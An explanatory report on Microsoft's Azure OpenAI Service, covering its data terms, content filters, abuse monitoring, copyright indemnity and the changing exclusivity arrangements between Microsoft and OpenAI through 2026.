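# Azure OpenAI Service and the terms on which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models

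## What the service is and what a customer buys

Azure OpenAI Service is a Microsoft product that lets businesses pay to use OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, develops the models. Microsoft runs them in its own data centers and sells access under its own contract, billing and usage policies. Microsoft previewed the service in November 2021, made it generally available in January 2023, and has since folded it into Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building AI applications.

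OpenAI also sells access directly through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its output. This API is the obvious alternative to the Azure service, and for most of that service's life it was close to the only one, because no other major cloud company could resell OpenAI's models until April 2026.

The customer buys access to a model without a chat window or finished application, so its own programmers have to build whatever its staff or clients will see.

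### One request, from the application and back

An insurer might want software to summarize claim letters. An administrator creates a Foundry resource in the insurer's Azure account, chooses its location, and deploys an OpenAI model in it under a chosen name. The insurer's application then sends each letter, with an instruction, to the resource's web address. In Microsoft's (2025) sample code, the request includes an access key and the deployment's name. The sample uses OpenAI's library with the customer's Azure address, so a developer who already uses OpenAI's API directly has little code to rewrite.

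Microsoft's filters check the prompt for harmful content, the model writes its summary, and the filters check the summary before it goes back to the application. The model itself retains nothing from the exchange. Azure counts the tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and adds the charge to the insurer's bill.

OpenAI takes no part in this. Microsoft's data documentation states that Microsoft hosts the models in its own Azure environment and that they do not interact with OpenAI's services, such as ChatGPT or the OpenAI API. Microsoft's data protection addendum, a standard attachment to its contracts, governs how it handles the letters. Microsoft also sends the invoice. VentureBeat reported at the time of the preview that Microsoft was presenting this as a convenience, since customers would get a single Azure bill, while customers of the direct API paid OpenAI separately.

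### How Microsoft came to sell OpenAI's models

The arrangement goes back to July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed a lot of money for computing and planned to raise it by licensing some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercializing it. OpenAI chose this over building a product, the most obvious way to raise the money, because a product would have meant "changing our focus."

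Eleven months later, in June 2020, OpenAI launched a product anyway: an API whose main attraction was GPT-3, then its most powerful language model. That September it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, and the two companies described the deal differently. Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" the model. OpenAI (2020) left out "exclusively" and stressed that the deal had no effect on customers of its own API. The accounts are compatible because Microsoft acquired the right to build GPT-3 into its own products and services, while OpenAI kept the right to sell access to it. Microsoft acknowledged this in the same post and added that OpenAI's API ran on Azure.

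Microsoft began reselling OpenAI's models in November 2021, at Ignite, its annual conference. *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models* describes an invitation-only service that offered GPT-3 to customers whose planned uses Microsoft had screened. The service became generally available in January 2023, with GPT-3.5, the code-writing model Codex and the image generator DALL-E 2, but Microsoft still required developers to apply and describe their intended use.

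### Azure or OpenAI direct

Microsoft offers the same model as OpenAI, so from the start its case for buying through Azure has rested on the controls around the model. At the preview, Microsoft said that some potential customers of OpenAI's API needed more security, access management, private networking, data protection or capacity than it offered. On Azure, a large company can control access to the model with the same accounts and permissions it uses for its other Azure services, and can keep the traffic on a private network. A company that already uses Azure has probably also put Microsoft through its legal and security reviews, so it doesn't have to repeat them for OpenAI.

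Microsoft gave that description of OpenAI's own API five years ago, and the gap between the two services has since narrowed. OpenAI stopped training on API customers' data by default in March 2023 and began offering them European data residency in February 2025.

An Azure customer's choice of deployment type determines where Microsoft may process its prompts and outputs. With a standard deployment, Microsoft processes them within the geography the customer picks. With a "DataZone" deployment, it may process them anywhere in the United States for a resource located there, or in any EU member state for a resource in the EU. By July 2026 Microsoft was also advertising an Asia-Pacific zone for OpenAI's most advanced models. With a "Global" deployment, processing may happen in any geography where Microsoft has deployed the model. Stored data stays in the customer's chosen geography in all these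 cases, so a European company that picks Global can store its data in Europe while its prompts may be processed on another continent.

Microsoft advertised "industry-leading uptime" in January 2023 but gave no number. Customers can compare reliability terms in the service-level agreement, the part of a cloud contract that sets an uptime percentage and the credit a customer receives when the seller misses it. Microsoft also said at the time that GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers, ran on the same production service it sold to customers, which gives the company its own reason to keep the service running.

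Customers can pay in two main ways. Under pay-as-you-go, they pay for the tokens they use and share capacity with other customers. Or they can reserve capacity in provisioned throughput units (PTUs), which give steadier performance but cost the same whether or not the customer uses them. Customers can move a reservation between models hosted on Azure, according to a catalog description reproduced in Aspire, a Microsoft toolkit for cloud applications. Reservation suits heavy, regular traffic, and it is worth more when computing power is short. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) told investors that demand for Azure still exceeded its available capacity.

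OpenAI's direct API has given customers new models sooner than Azure, at least in the early years. GPT-3 reached OpenAI's own customers in June 2020 and Azure's invited ones seventeen months later. When the Azure service opened generally in January 2023, ChatGPT had been public since November, and Microsoft said only that its customers would get it "soon." The delay now seems much shorter, though there is little firm evidence. Microsoft documented OpenAI's latest real-time translation and transcription models for Azure in May 2026, but its release log does not show how long after OpenAI they arrived. Microsoft often releases new models and features first as previews, which it warns may follow different privacy practices and may not meet all of its usual storage conditions. A buyer who chose Azure for its data terms should check that they apply to the newest models.

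### What happens to the customer's data

Those terms appear on a documentation page about "Azure Direct Models," Microsoft's name for a group of models it hosts itself, including OpenAI's. This report uses the page's wording as of May 2026. Microsoft last revised the page on October 3, 2025, according to its change log.

Microsoft commits that nobody will use a customer's prompts, outputs or uploaded training data to train generative foundation models "without your permission or instruction." It sets a similar condition on using this data to improve its own or other companies' products.

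The commitments about OpenAI contain no such exception. Microsoft states that the customer's prompts, outputs and training data are not available to OpenAI or the other companies whose models are in the group, and that these companies do not use them to improve their models or services. If a customer fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples, only that customer can use the result.

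What the service stores depends on which features the customer turns on. The model stores nothing from a plain request, but several optional features need to keep data to work. For example, the Responses API stores the history of a conversation so that the application does not have to resend it with each request. Customers can also upload files or save pairs of prompts and outputs for later testing. Microsoft encrypts this material and keeps it in the customer's own Azure resource, in the same geography. The customer can delete it at any time and can in most cases supply its own encryption key.

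Microsoft may also store prompts and outputs for abuse monitoring, its system for detecting breaches of its rules. Although prompts are not available to OpenAI, Microsoft's employees may read a sample of prompts and outputs when the system finds signs of misuse. Microsoft stores that sample in the geography of the customer's resource, and for models deployed in the European Economic Area, the employees are located there too. Some customers can get approval to switch off this storage and human review.

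### Three products it is easily confused with

Copilot is Microsoft's brand for finished assistants, such as those in Word, Excel and programmers' tools. It is easily confused with Azure OpenAI Service because OpenAI's models power much of it. But a company buys Microsoft 365 Copilot mainly by the seat, for employees to use as it comes, and Microsoft chooses the models behind it. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported the two businesses separately, with over 30 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats and 100,000 Foundry customers.

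OpenAI is also an Azure customer. It rents computing power there to train and run its models, and in January 2023 Microsoft described Azure as the core computing power behind OpenAI's API. At that time, requests to the direct API and to Azure OpenAI Service both ran on Microsoft's machines, but under different contracts. OpenAI's spending commitments account for much of the growth in Microsoft's backlog of contracted commercial business. In July 2026 Microsoft put that backlog at $678 billion, up 84% in a year, or 25% excluding OpenAI. This spending is separate from Microsoft's revenue from reselling OpenAI's models, though headlines about "OpenAI on Azure" often refer to the spending.

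ChatGPT Enterprise is the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to companies. Employees log in to use it, and the company signs a contract with OpenAI, whose data terms apply. Microsoft's documentation about where prompts go and who can read them does not apply to it. A company may well use ChatGPT Enterprise for its staff and Azure OpenAI Service in its own software.

### One supplier among many in Foundry

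Customers now reach the service through Foundry, where model access is only part of what Microsoft sells. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) covers models, agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps), developer tools, training and governance.

In July 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the catalog had over 11,000 models, including those of OpenAI, its rivals Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, and Microsoft's own MAI family. Foundry had 80,000 customers in October 2025, according to CIO Dive, and 100,000 in July 2026, a rise of a quarter in nine months. Nadella said that Foundry's revenue had more than doubled in a year but did not give a dollar figure. Azure as a whole had revenue of $33.17 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026).

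It is harder to tell how many of these customers use anything besides OpenAI's models. On the April 2026 call, Microsoft said that over 10,000 had used more than one model, that 5,000 had used open-source models, and that the number using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's had doubled in a quarter. The 10,000 figure is little more than a tenth of the customer base, and it would presumably include a company that had tried two OpenAI models. It is clearer that use of multiple suppliers is growing. By July, the number of customers building with several suppliers' models had grown fivefold since the start of the year. Some customers are also heavy users. In April, over 300 were on track to process more than a trillion tokens each during the year.

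A customer who switches models inside Foundry may also switch contracts. For Meta and Mistral models listed as partner offerings, Microsoft says the supplier sets the price and license terms, while Microsoft hosts the model and processes the data. According to an April 2026 answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, Anthropic operates its Claude models, data is processed on infrastructure outside Microsoft's, and no single document covers how long anyone retains that data. The insurer with its claim letters could therefore lose the data terms it signed up for by changing one name in its code, from an OpenAI deployment to a Claude one.

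Microsoft has been making that kind of switch easier. Foundry customers can deploy a router that picks a model for each prompt, and they pay according to the model it picks. Nadella told investors in July that in Microsoft's system "every model is substitutable," and gave the example of a small Microsoft model that matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. On the October call, he presented routing as a way to keep customers from getting stuck with any one model (Millward, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, 2026). Microsoft announced another batch of its own models in November (Microsoft AI, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*, 2026).

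## Who may use the service and how its content is filtered

Microsoft decides who may use each of OpenAI's models on Azure, uses filters to block individual prompts and outputs, and monitors usage for patterns of misuse. Its code of conduct also prohibits certain uses, even when the filters don't block them.

### Who gets in

Microsoft also limited what early customers could do with the service after approving them. Under an earlier version of Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, customers could use the models only for purposes they had selected on a registration form, and they had to submit any new ones separately. An insurer approved to summarize claim letters, for example, would have had to submit a new use to Microsoft before building a chatbot for policyholders. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, also an older document, restricted the service to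 "approved enterprise customers and partners."

Most buyers no longer need approval to use the service. According to its current Limited Access page, which is undated, Microsoft treats all Azure customers as eligible unless it states otherwise, and lets them use the models for anything that its product terms and code of conduct allow. They need approval only to use a model that Microsoft designates as Limited Access, to turn off filters, or to change abuse monitoring. For example, customers had to register and meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria to use OpenAI's reasoning model o1 when it came to Azure in December 2024, according to *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*. An undated page on Limited Access across Microsoft's AI services says that the company usually contacts applicants within 5 to 10 business days.

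The older system still appears to apply in Azure Government, a separate cloud for the US public sector. An undated Microsoft form, *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud*, allows customers to use the service only for use cases they have registered.

Most customers no longer need approval for their use case, so the code of conduct matters more. Version 2.0, dated April 1, 2025, covers all of Microsoft's enterprise AI services, including OpenAI's models. Among other things, customers may not use these services for unlawful surveillance, for erotic or romantic chatbots, or to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices. They also may not let an application make decisions that could seriously affect someone's finances, job or legal position without appropriate human oversight. The insurer can therefore have a model summarize claim letters but can't let it reject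 claims on its own. Customers who break the code may lose access at Microsoft's "sole discretion."

Microsoft now knows less in advance about what each customer is doing, so it depends more on catching problems as requests pass through the service.

### What the filters block

Microsoft's content filters, now called "Guardrails," are classifiers separate from the OpenAI model. They check for four kinds of harm (hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm) and rate each as safe, low, medium or high. By default the service blocks anything rated medium or high, as Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* explains.

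Other checks give a yes or no instead of a rating. One examines prompts for jailbreaks, attempts to manipulate a model into ignoring its rules. Two more examine outputs, one for protected text and one for code from public repositories. Microsoft announced these checks as previews in November 2023 (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*). Microsoft's undated page on default safety policies now lists them among the defaults for text models. Image generators have additional prompt checks, including ones for public figures, deceptive pictures of political candidates, and studio characters. The default policies cover every OpenAI model on Azure except Whisper, which transcribes speech.

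When a filter blocks something, the customer's software receives either an HTTP 400 error, the web's standard code for a bad request, labeled "content_filter," or a response that gives "content_filter" as the reason the output ended. In both cases, the details identify the category that triggered the block. Developers have to handle both cases, or a user may see only an unexplained failure.

### A hospital's questions about self-harm

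Microsoft publishes definitions for each severity level. For self-harm in text they come to roughly this:

| Level | What Microsoft includes | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Medical, educational and statistical uses of the terms; first aid | Passes |
| Low | Personal experiences, including seeking professional help; suicide in fiction | Passes |
| Medium | Wishes, fantasies or personal experiences; seeking or giving advice on how to self-harm; mocking victims | Blocked |
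| High | Instructions on methods; glorifying suicide | Blocked |

Suppose a hospital builds an assistant on the service. A nurse asks it for the warning signs of self-harm in teenagers. This should pass as safe because it is a medical question. A patient writes that they have had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's death and asks for advice. That message should also pass, because Microsoft gives a very similar one as its example of low severity.

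A psychiatrist might ask for a summary of a note that says a patient reports past suicidal thoughts. The note is medical, which suggests a safe rating, but it also describes a personal experience. Microsoft lists personal experiences under both low and medium severity. The default filter allows low and blocks medium, so Microsoft's definitions don't settle whether the note should pass.

In *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, Müller (2025) reported that the service reliably blocked routine phrases in medical transcription software that Müller's company was extending to psychologists and psychiatrists. The blocked phrases included a statement that a patient had no intention of self-injury. The company had already adjusted its filters and requested an exception, and said it would have to change providers if nothing improved. A support moderator for Microsoft conceded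 that the filters produce false positives on clinical language because the system cannot inherently tell an assessment from an expression of intent.

Any customer can adjust the severity thresholds. Turning a filter partially or fully off requires Microsoft's approval, and only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible program can apply. The moderator told Müller that Microsoft does not support full removal of self-harm protections on general-purpose endpoints, but grants narrow exceptions for tightly controlled clinical settings. This is hard to reconcile with the Limited Access page, which offers a way to turn filters fully off. The page is probably the better guide to the policy, but Müller's company had seen no result from its request.

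Even with approval, the hospital would have to follow the code of conduct, which applies whatever the filter settings. Read literally, the code prohibits content that "describes" self-injury, with no exception for medicine. Microsoft presumably does not mean to ban psychiatric records, but the code as written prohibits more than the filter blocks.

No known independent study measures how often these filters err. Müller's complaint is evidence that false positives happen, but not of how often they happen or how much harmful text gets through. Microsoft says it trained and tested the four harm classifiers for text specifically in eight languages, including English, Spanish and Chinese, and that quality may vary in others. It tells customers to do their own testing. A hospital, for example, would need to run a large set of its own notes through the service and count the mistakes.

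### What Microsoft reviews afterwards

The filters check each request separately, while abuse monitoring covers many requests from the same customer. Microsoft's *Abuse Monitoring*, which the Illinois ARDC, the regulator of that state's lawyers, dates September 30, 2025, describes a system that uses the classifiers' ratings to score how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether it looks deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score.

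Microsoft may then have another AI model review a sample of the flagged prompts and outputs. If that review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain, an employee may read them and confirm or correct the result. When Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can suspend or terminate access if the customer does nothing, or if the abuse is severe or recurring.

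The automated review stores no prompts or outputs, but human review requires a stored copy. It is unclear how long Microsoft keeps that copy. In September 2024, Microsoft's documentation still gave a limit of up to 30 days for storing all prompts and outputs. After Microsoft removed that sentence, Simon (2025) asked on its forum, in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, whether the policy still stood, and a Microsoft employee replied in February 2025 that it did. The October 2025 revision of Microsoft's data page gives no period. Thirty days is the best available figure, but customers who need to rely on it should get it in writing.

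The employees who read the stored material work on secured machines, look up individual requests by number and need a manager's approval for access.

Customers with highly sensitive data can apply for an exemption from this storage and review, which Microsoft calls "modified abuse monitoring." The eligibility rules are the same as for turning off filters, though Microsoft may apply stricter rules for some advanced models. An approved customer can confirm the exemption in the Azure portal, where the "ContentLogging" setting should be "false." Automated review may still continue. If it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again.

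### Confidentiality against oversight

Lawyers and doctors often may not let an outsider read what their clients and patients tell them, however careful the outsider is. eDiscovery Today's *Microsoft Employees Might Review* (2024) relayed the complaint of a writer who had assumed that relying on Microsoft for AI was like relying on it for cloud storage, and concluded, "I was wrong." These professions also produce a lot of text that a filter might flag, such as psychiatric notes and criminal defense files. When a classifier wrongly flags a confidential document, a reviewer may see it.

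A filter that checks one request at a time can miss someone who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. Review also helps honest customers, because a reviewer can correct a false alarm before they lose access.

Automated review without storage is a reasonable compromise for customers who can get it, but eligibility depends on the customer's commercial relationship with Microsoft as well as the sensitivity of the customer's data. A two-person therapy practice, for example, owes its patients the same confidentiality as a hospital chain but is much less likely to have a Microsoft account team.

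### The copyright indemnity

Microsoft also gives customers a financial reason to keep some of the safeguards on. If someone sues a customer for copyright infringement over the service's outputs, Microsoft promises to defend the customer and pay any judgment against it, as long as the customer had the required safeguards in place. *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists these safeguards. The page is undated, but its requirements took effect in 2023 and 2024.

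All customers who want this protection must give the model a standing instruction not to infringe copyright. They must also test whether their application reproduces other people's material, deal with any significant problem and keep the report. Further requirements depend on what the application is for:

- An open-ended writing tool must have the jailbreak and protected-text checks set to block.
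- A code-writing tool must have the jailbreak check set to block. Its protected-code check may simply label matches, but then the customer must comply with any license the label cites.

Some customers use an asynchronous filter, which can flag an output after the application has received it. The indemnity does not cover text that this filter later flags as protected. A customer who makes a claim has to show that it met all the requirements. When Microsoft adds a requirement for an existing product, customers have six months to adopt it.

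The four harm filters are not on the list of requirements for copyright protection. A hospital that got approval to turn off the self-harm filter could apparently keep its protection, but a publisher with a writing tool would lose it by turning off the jailbreak check, even if the check kept rejecting legitimate prompts.

### Facial recognition by US police

In June 2020, before Azure OpenAI Service existed, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition technology to US police departments until a national law governed it (Vanian 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). In May 2024, Microsoft added a ban on facial recognition for US police to the service's code of conduct.

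Some early coverage overstated the change. Slashdot's *Microsoft Bans US Police Departments From Using Enterprise AI Tool* quoted a TechCrunch report that Microsoft had banned US police from any use of generative AI through the service. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2024) correctly described a ban on facial recognition. The 2025 code does not prevent a police department from using an OpenAI model to summarize documents, for example.

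In the 2025 code, the ban covers all of Microsoft's enterprise AI services and applies to any "state or local police department in the United States," which leaves out federal agencies such as the FBI. A separate clause covers law enforcement worldwide, but only for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras and dashcams, in uncontrolled settings.

Police who fall outside both clauses must still follow the code's general rules. One forbids customers to identify people by their faces unless Microsoft has approved them for modified filters or modified abuse monitoring. Another, which has no such exception, forbids real-time identification or persistent tracking of people without their valid consent.

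The filters help enforce this part of the code. For chat models that accept images, the default checks include one for prompts meant to identify individuals.

### The Israeli military's use of Azure

Filters are much less useful when harmless text serves a harmful purpose. In 2025 the Associated Press and The Guardian reported that Israel's Ministry of Defense had relied heavily on Azure to store intelligence, translate communications and support AI systems tied to airstrikes in Gaza, according to SC Media's *Microsoft cuts services to Israeli military unit*.

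Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to investigate further. In May 2025, after interviews with dozens of employees, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms. It also said it could not see what customers did on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

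On August 6 The Guardian reported that a military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft's terms prohibit this, and the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* on September 25 that Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry. The company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The evidence came from Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements and emails, and Smith said the company had not looked at the ministry's content.

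Most of these facts concern Azure generally, since storing recordings does not require an OpenAI model. Microsoft confirmed that it sold the ministry AI services, including translation, but did not say in its May statement or in Smith's message whether any of these services used OpenAI's models. The case is better evidence of how Microsoft enforces its terms than of misuse of those models.

It does expose a limit that would apply to them as well, since a translated phone call between two civilians may contain nothing that a filter would rate as harmful. Abuse monitoring could easily miss the surveillance too, because it looks mainly for harmful content and deliberate attempts to produce it. Smith did not say whether abuse monitoring had flagged anything or whether the ministry had an exemption. He acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because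 of its privacy commitments.

Those commitments explain only part of the first review's failure. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the human rights institute IHRB, attributes the clean result partly to the people who knew most staying silent. When Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026, The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* criticized the inquiry because nobody had examined the contents of the military's data. That is a serious gap in the findings, but a hospital or law firm would not want Microsoft to open its files whenever a newspaper made an allegation.

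In response, Microsoft said it would strengthen its pre-contract reviews for national security work and reexamine how it manages security clearances in some countries, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026). For national security customers, Microsoft is moving back toward the kind of advance screening it has dropped for most buyers of OpenAI's models.

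## What Microsoft's exclusivity covered and how it ended

Until April 2026, Microsoft held several exclusive rights over OpenAI's business, and news coverage often treated them as one. There were four:

- Supplying computing power: OpenAI had to rent from Azure the machines that trained and ran its models.
- Licensing the technology: Microsoft could build OpenAI's models into its own products, and OpenAI could not give other companies the same rights.
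- Hosting the API: requests to OpenAI's API had to run on Azure, whoever sold the access.
- Reselling the models: no other major cloud company could sell OpenAI's main models from its own catalog.

These rights did not stop OpenAI from selling its API directly. Microsoft (2023) said when it announced a new investment in January 2023 that each company could "independently commercialize" the technology, and OpenAI (2023) named both its own API and Azure OpenAI Service as ways to reach customers. Two years later, Microsoft (2025) still described the models as available on its own platforms and "direct from OpenAI."

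The companies' announcements do not list resale as a separate term. Microsoft was the only cloud reseller, apparently because Amazon could not run GPT-4 on its own machines without breaching Microsoft's hosting and licensing rights. Amazon could perhaps have resold access to a model running on Azure, but it would have been sending its customers' data to a competitor.

| Right | January 2023 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
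|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Azure only | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | No first refusal | Azure is "primary" |
| Technology license | Microsoft may use the models | Rights run through 2030 | Exclusive until AGI; model and product rights through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| API hosting | Azure only | Azure only | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security | Any cloud |
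| Resale by cloud companies | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Any cloud company |

### Computing power went first

In January 2023, Azure's exclusivity covered all of OpenAI's work, including research, products and the API. That became a problem as OpenAI's need for computing power grew. On January 21, 2025, Microsoft gave up exclusivity on new capacity in return for a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to offer Microsoft a contract before going to a competitor. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training.

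GeekWire connected the change to Stargate, the $500 billion data center project that OpenAI, Oracle and others announced at the White House the same day. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI also made a deal that summer to run services on Google's cloud.

OpenAI could now train a model on another company's machines, but it still had to serve the model to API customers from Azure.

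### The October 2025 agreement

In 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's support to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. Microsoft agreed, ended up with about 27% of the new company, and renegotiated the commercial terms. OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) published the same summary of the agreement on October 28.

Microsoft would keep its exclusive license and API exclusivity until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches or exceeds human intelligence across a wide range of tasks. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The panel mattered because OpenAI could gain commercially from an early declaration, which would free it to sell through Amazon and Google. The companies did not publish the contract's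 definition of AGI or name the panel's members.

If AGI had been verified, Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity but kept its access. The companies extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails." Microsoft could therefore have kept selling the models through Azure, but with more competition.

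The companies set a separate time limit on Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Those rights would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. This category included models that OpenAI meant only for research or internal use, but not model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the code that runs models. Microsoft had no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

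Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. The companies described those limits as far above the scale of the systems then used to train leading models.

OpenAI gained several ways around Azure:

- It could develop some products with other companies. Any that were API products had to run on Azure, but non-API products could run on any cloud.
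- It could give US national security customers API access on any cloud.
- It no longer had to offer Microsoft its computing contracts first.
- It could release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria.

The first announced exception to API exclusivity was for national security. The reason was probably practical, because an agency with classified systems on Amazon's cloud cannot easily move them to Azure just to use one model.

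The distinction between API and non-API products was harder to apply, and the companies did not define either term in their announcement. The insurer's claim-letter software clearly uses an API, and ChatGPT Enterprise is clearly a finished product, but much of what AI companies now sell falls somewhere in between.

OpenAI also contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, beyond what it had already promised. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's future cloud contracts. The announcement gave no period for the spending. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45%, or about $281 billion, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders in the quarter to December 2025. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reported the commitment as still standing on October 30, 2026.

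### Open-weight models on Amazon's cloud

Amazon began offering OpenAI's gpt-oss models in August 2025, while Microsoft's API exclusivity was fully in force. OpenAI had released these two open-weight models under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Amazon could run its own copy of them, so customers' requests did not go through OpenAI's API and the hosting rule did not apply. Oracle began offering the models in the same way that November (*Access OpenAI gpt-oss models in OCI Generative AI*, 2025).

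Microsoft's exclusive license is harder to reconcile with the release, because an open license gives everyone rights that OpenAI was supposed to give only to Microsoft. The October agreement allowed such releases, but OpenAI had already made one two months earlier. Either Microsoft had consented to it or the older contract permitted it, but the companies have not explained which.

The models were useful but much weaker than OpenAI's best. Google Cloud's *OpenAI models* describes the larger one as nearly equal to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, on core reasoning tests. An Amazon customer who wanted GPT-5 still had to get it from Microsoft or OpenAI.

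Constellation Research's *Oracle adds OpenAI's GPT-5 to its database, cloud applications* describes another way Oracle offered GPT-5 that year, by building it into its business software. API exclusivity did not prevent this, provided that requests to the model ran on Azure. Oracle's customers would have been buying an Oracle application and, like customers of any other software company, might have used GPT-5 without knowing where it ran.

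### Amazon and the "stateless" API

In February 2026 OpenAI made a much bigger deal with Amazon. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents.

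In a joint statement the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the Amazon deal did not change their October terms and that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for "stateless" OpenAI APIs. Microsoft added that any stateless calls arising from OpenAI's work with Amazon would also run on Azure.

The October announcement had referred to API exclusivity without the word "stateless." A stateless API keeps no memory between requests, so the insurer's software has to send a claim letter again with every follow-up question.

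An agent service, by contrast, might spend three weeks resolving a disputed claim for the insurer. It has to store the letters, the policy, a record of what the agent has already checked, and which systems the agent may open. It also calls the model, perhaps hundreds of times, without the insurer requesting each call. The insurer is buying a continuing process, so Amazon and OpenAI could plausibly call this a non-API product and run it on Amazon's cloud.

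Microsoft could reasonably answer that each call to the model can be stateless even if the surrounding service stores memory, because the service can resend whatever the model needs. Amazon could then store the agent's memory, but the model would have to run on Azure. OpenAI could reply that the rule covered only the calls that customers make, not those made inside a product. The joint statement supports Microsoft's reading more than OpenAI's, since it expressly covers calls that result from the Amazon partnership, but it leaves unclear which calls those are.

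The limits of Microsoft's exclusivity were unclear even on Azure, where the Responses API, an ordinary developer tool, can store a conversation for the customer. Read literally, the terms might mean that the API was no longer exclusive once a customer turned on storage.

The companies said that OpenAI's own products, "including Frontier," would continue to run on Azure, although AWS had just become Frontier's distributor. Both statements can be true, since one company can sell a product that another hosts, but Amazon would have been marketing a service that ran on a rival's machines.

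Microsoft reportedly considered legal action over the deal in March, according to Windows Central's *The work we’re doing together remains ambitious*. It did not sue, and the two companies rewrote the contract instead.

### The April 2026 terms

On April 27, 2026, OpenAI gained the right to serve all its products on any cloud. That ended Microsoft's API exclusivity and its position as sole cloud reseller, and made the argument about stateless APIs irrelevant. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is now non-exclusive, so OpenAI can grant other cloud companies what PPC Land calls "comparable rights."

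Azure remains OpenAI's "primary" cloud, and OpenAI's products ship there first "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities." Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) both published this wording. The Next Web and Windows Central changed "and" to "or," though Windows Central also printed the original further down the page. Foley paraphrased the condition as "unable or unwilling."

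With "or," Microsoft loses its priority on a product as soon as it declines to support it, while with "and," it loses priority only if it is also unable to support the product. Read literally, the "and" wording would let Microsoft decline a product it could run and still delay its release elsewhere. That result is odd enough that the journalists may have guessed the intended meaning correctly, but both companies published "and," and the full contract is not public.

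OpenAI can use other clouds whether or not Microsoft is able and willing to support a product. That condition affects only which cloud gets the product first. Windows Central also misreported this, saying that OpenAI could work with other clouds if Microsoft could not or would not support a product.

Most of the AGI clause ended too. Exclusivity was gone, so it no longer depended on AGI, and the companies made OpenAI's remaining payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technological progress. The Next Web reported that the whole clause was gone and that Microsoft had been responsible for determining whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the October terms, however, OpenAI made the declaration and the panel verified it. The companies did not say in April what happened to Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, which verified AGI could have ended before 2030, so that part of the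 clause may survive.

### Which cloud gets new models first

On April 28, a day after the announcement, Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened a limited preview of OpenAI's models, including the week-old GPT-5.5, on Bedrock, its equivalent of Foundry (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By June, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were generally available there at the same prices OpenAI charged directly, according to InfoQ (2026). Customers could also count their usage toward spending they had already promised AWS.

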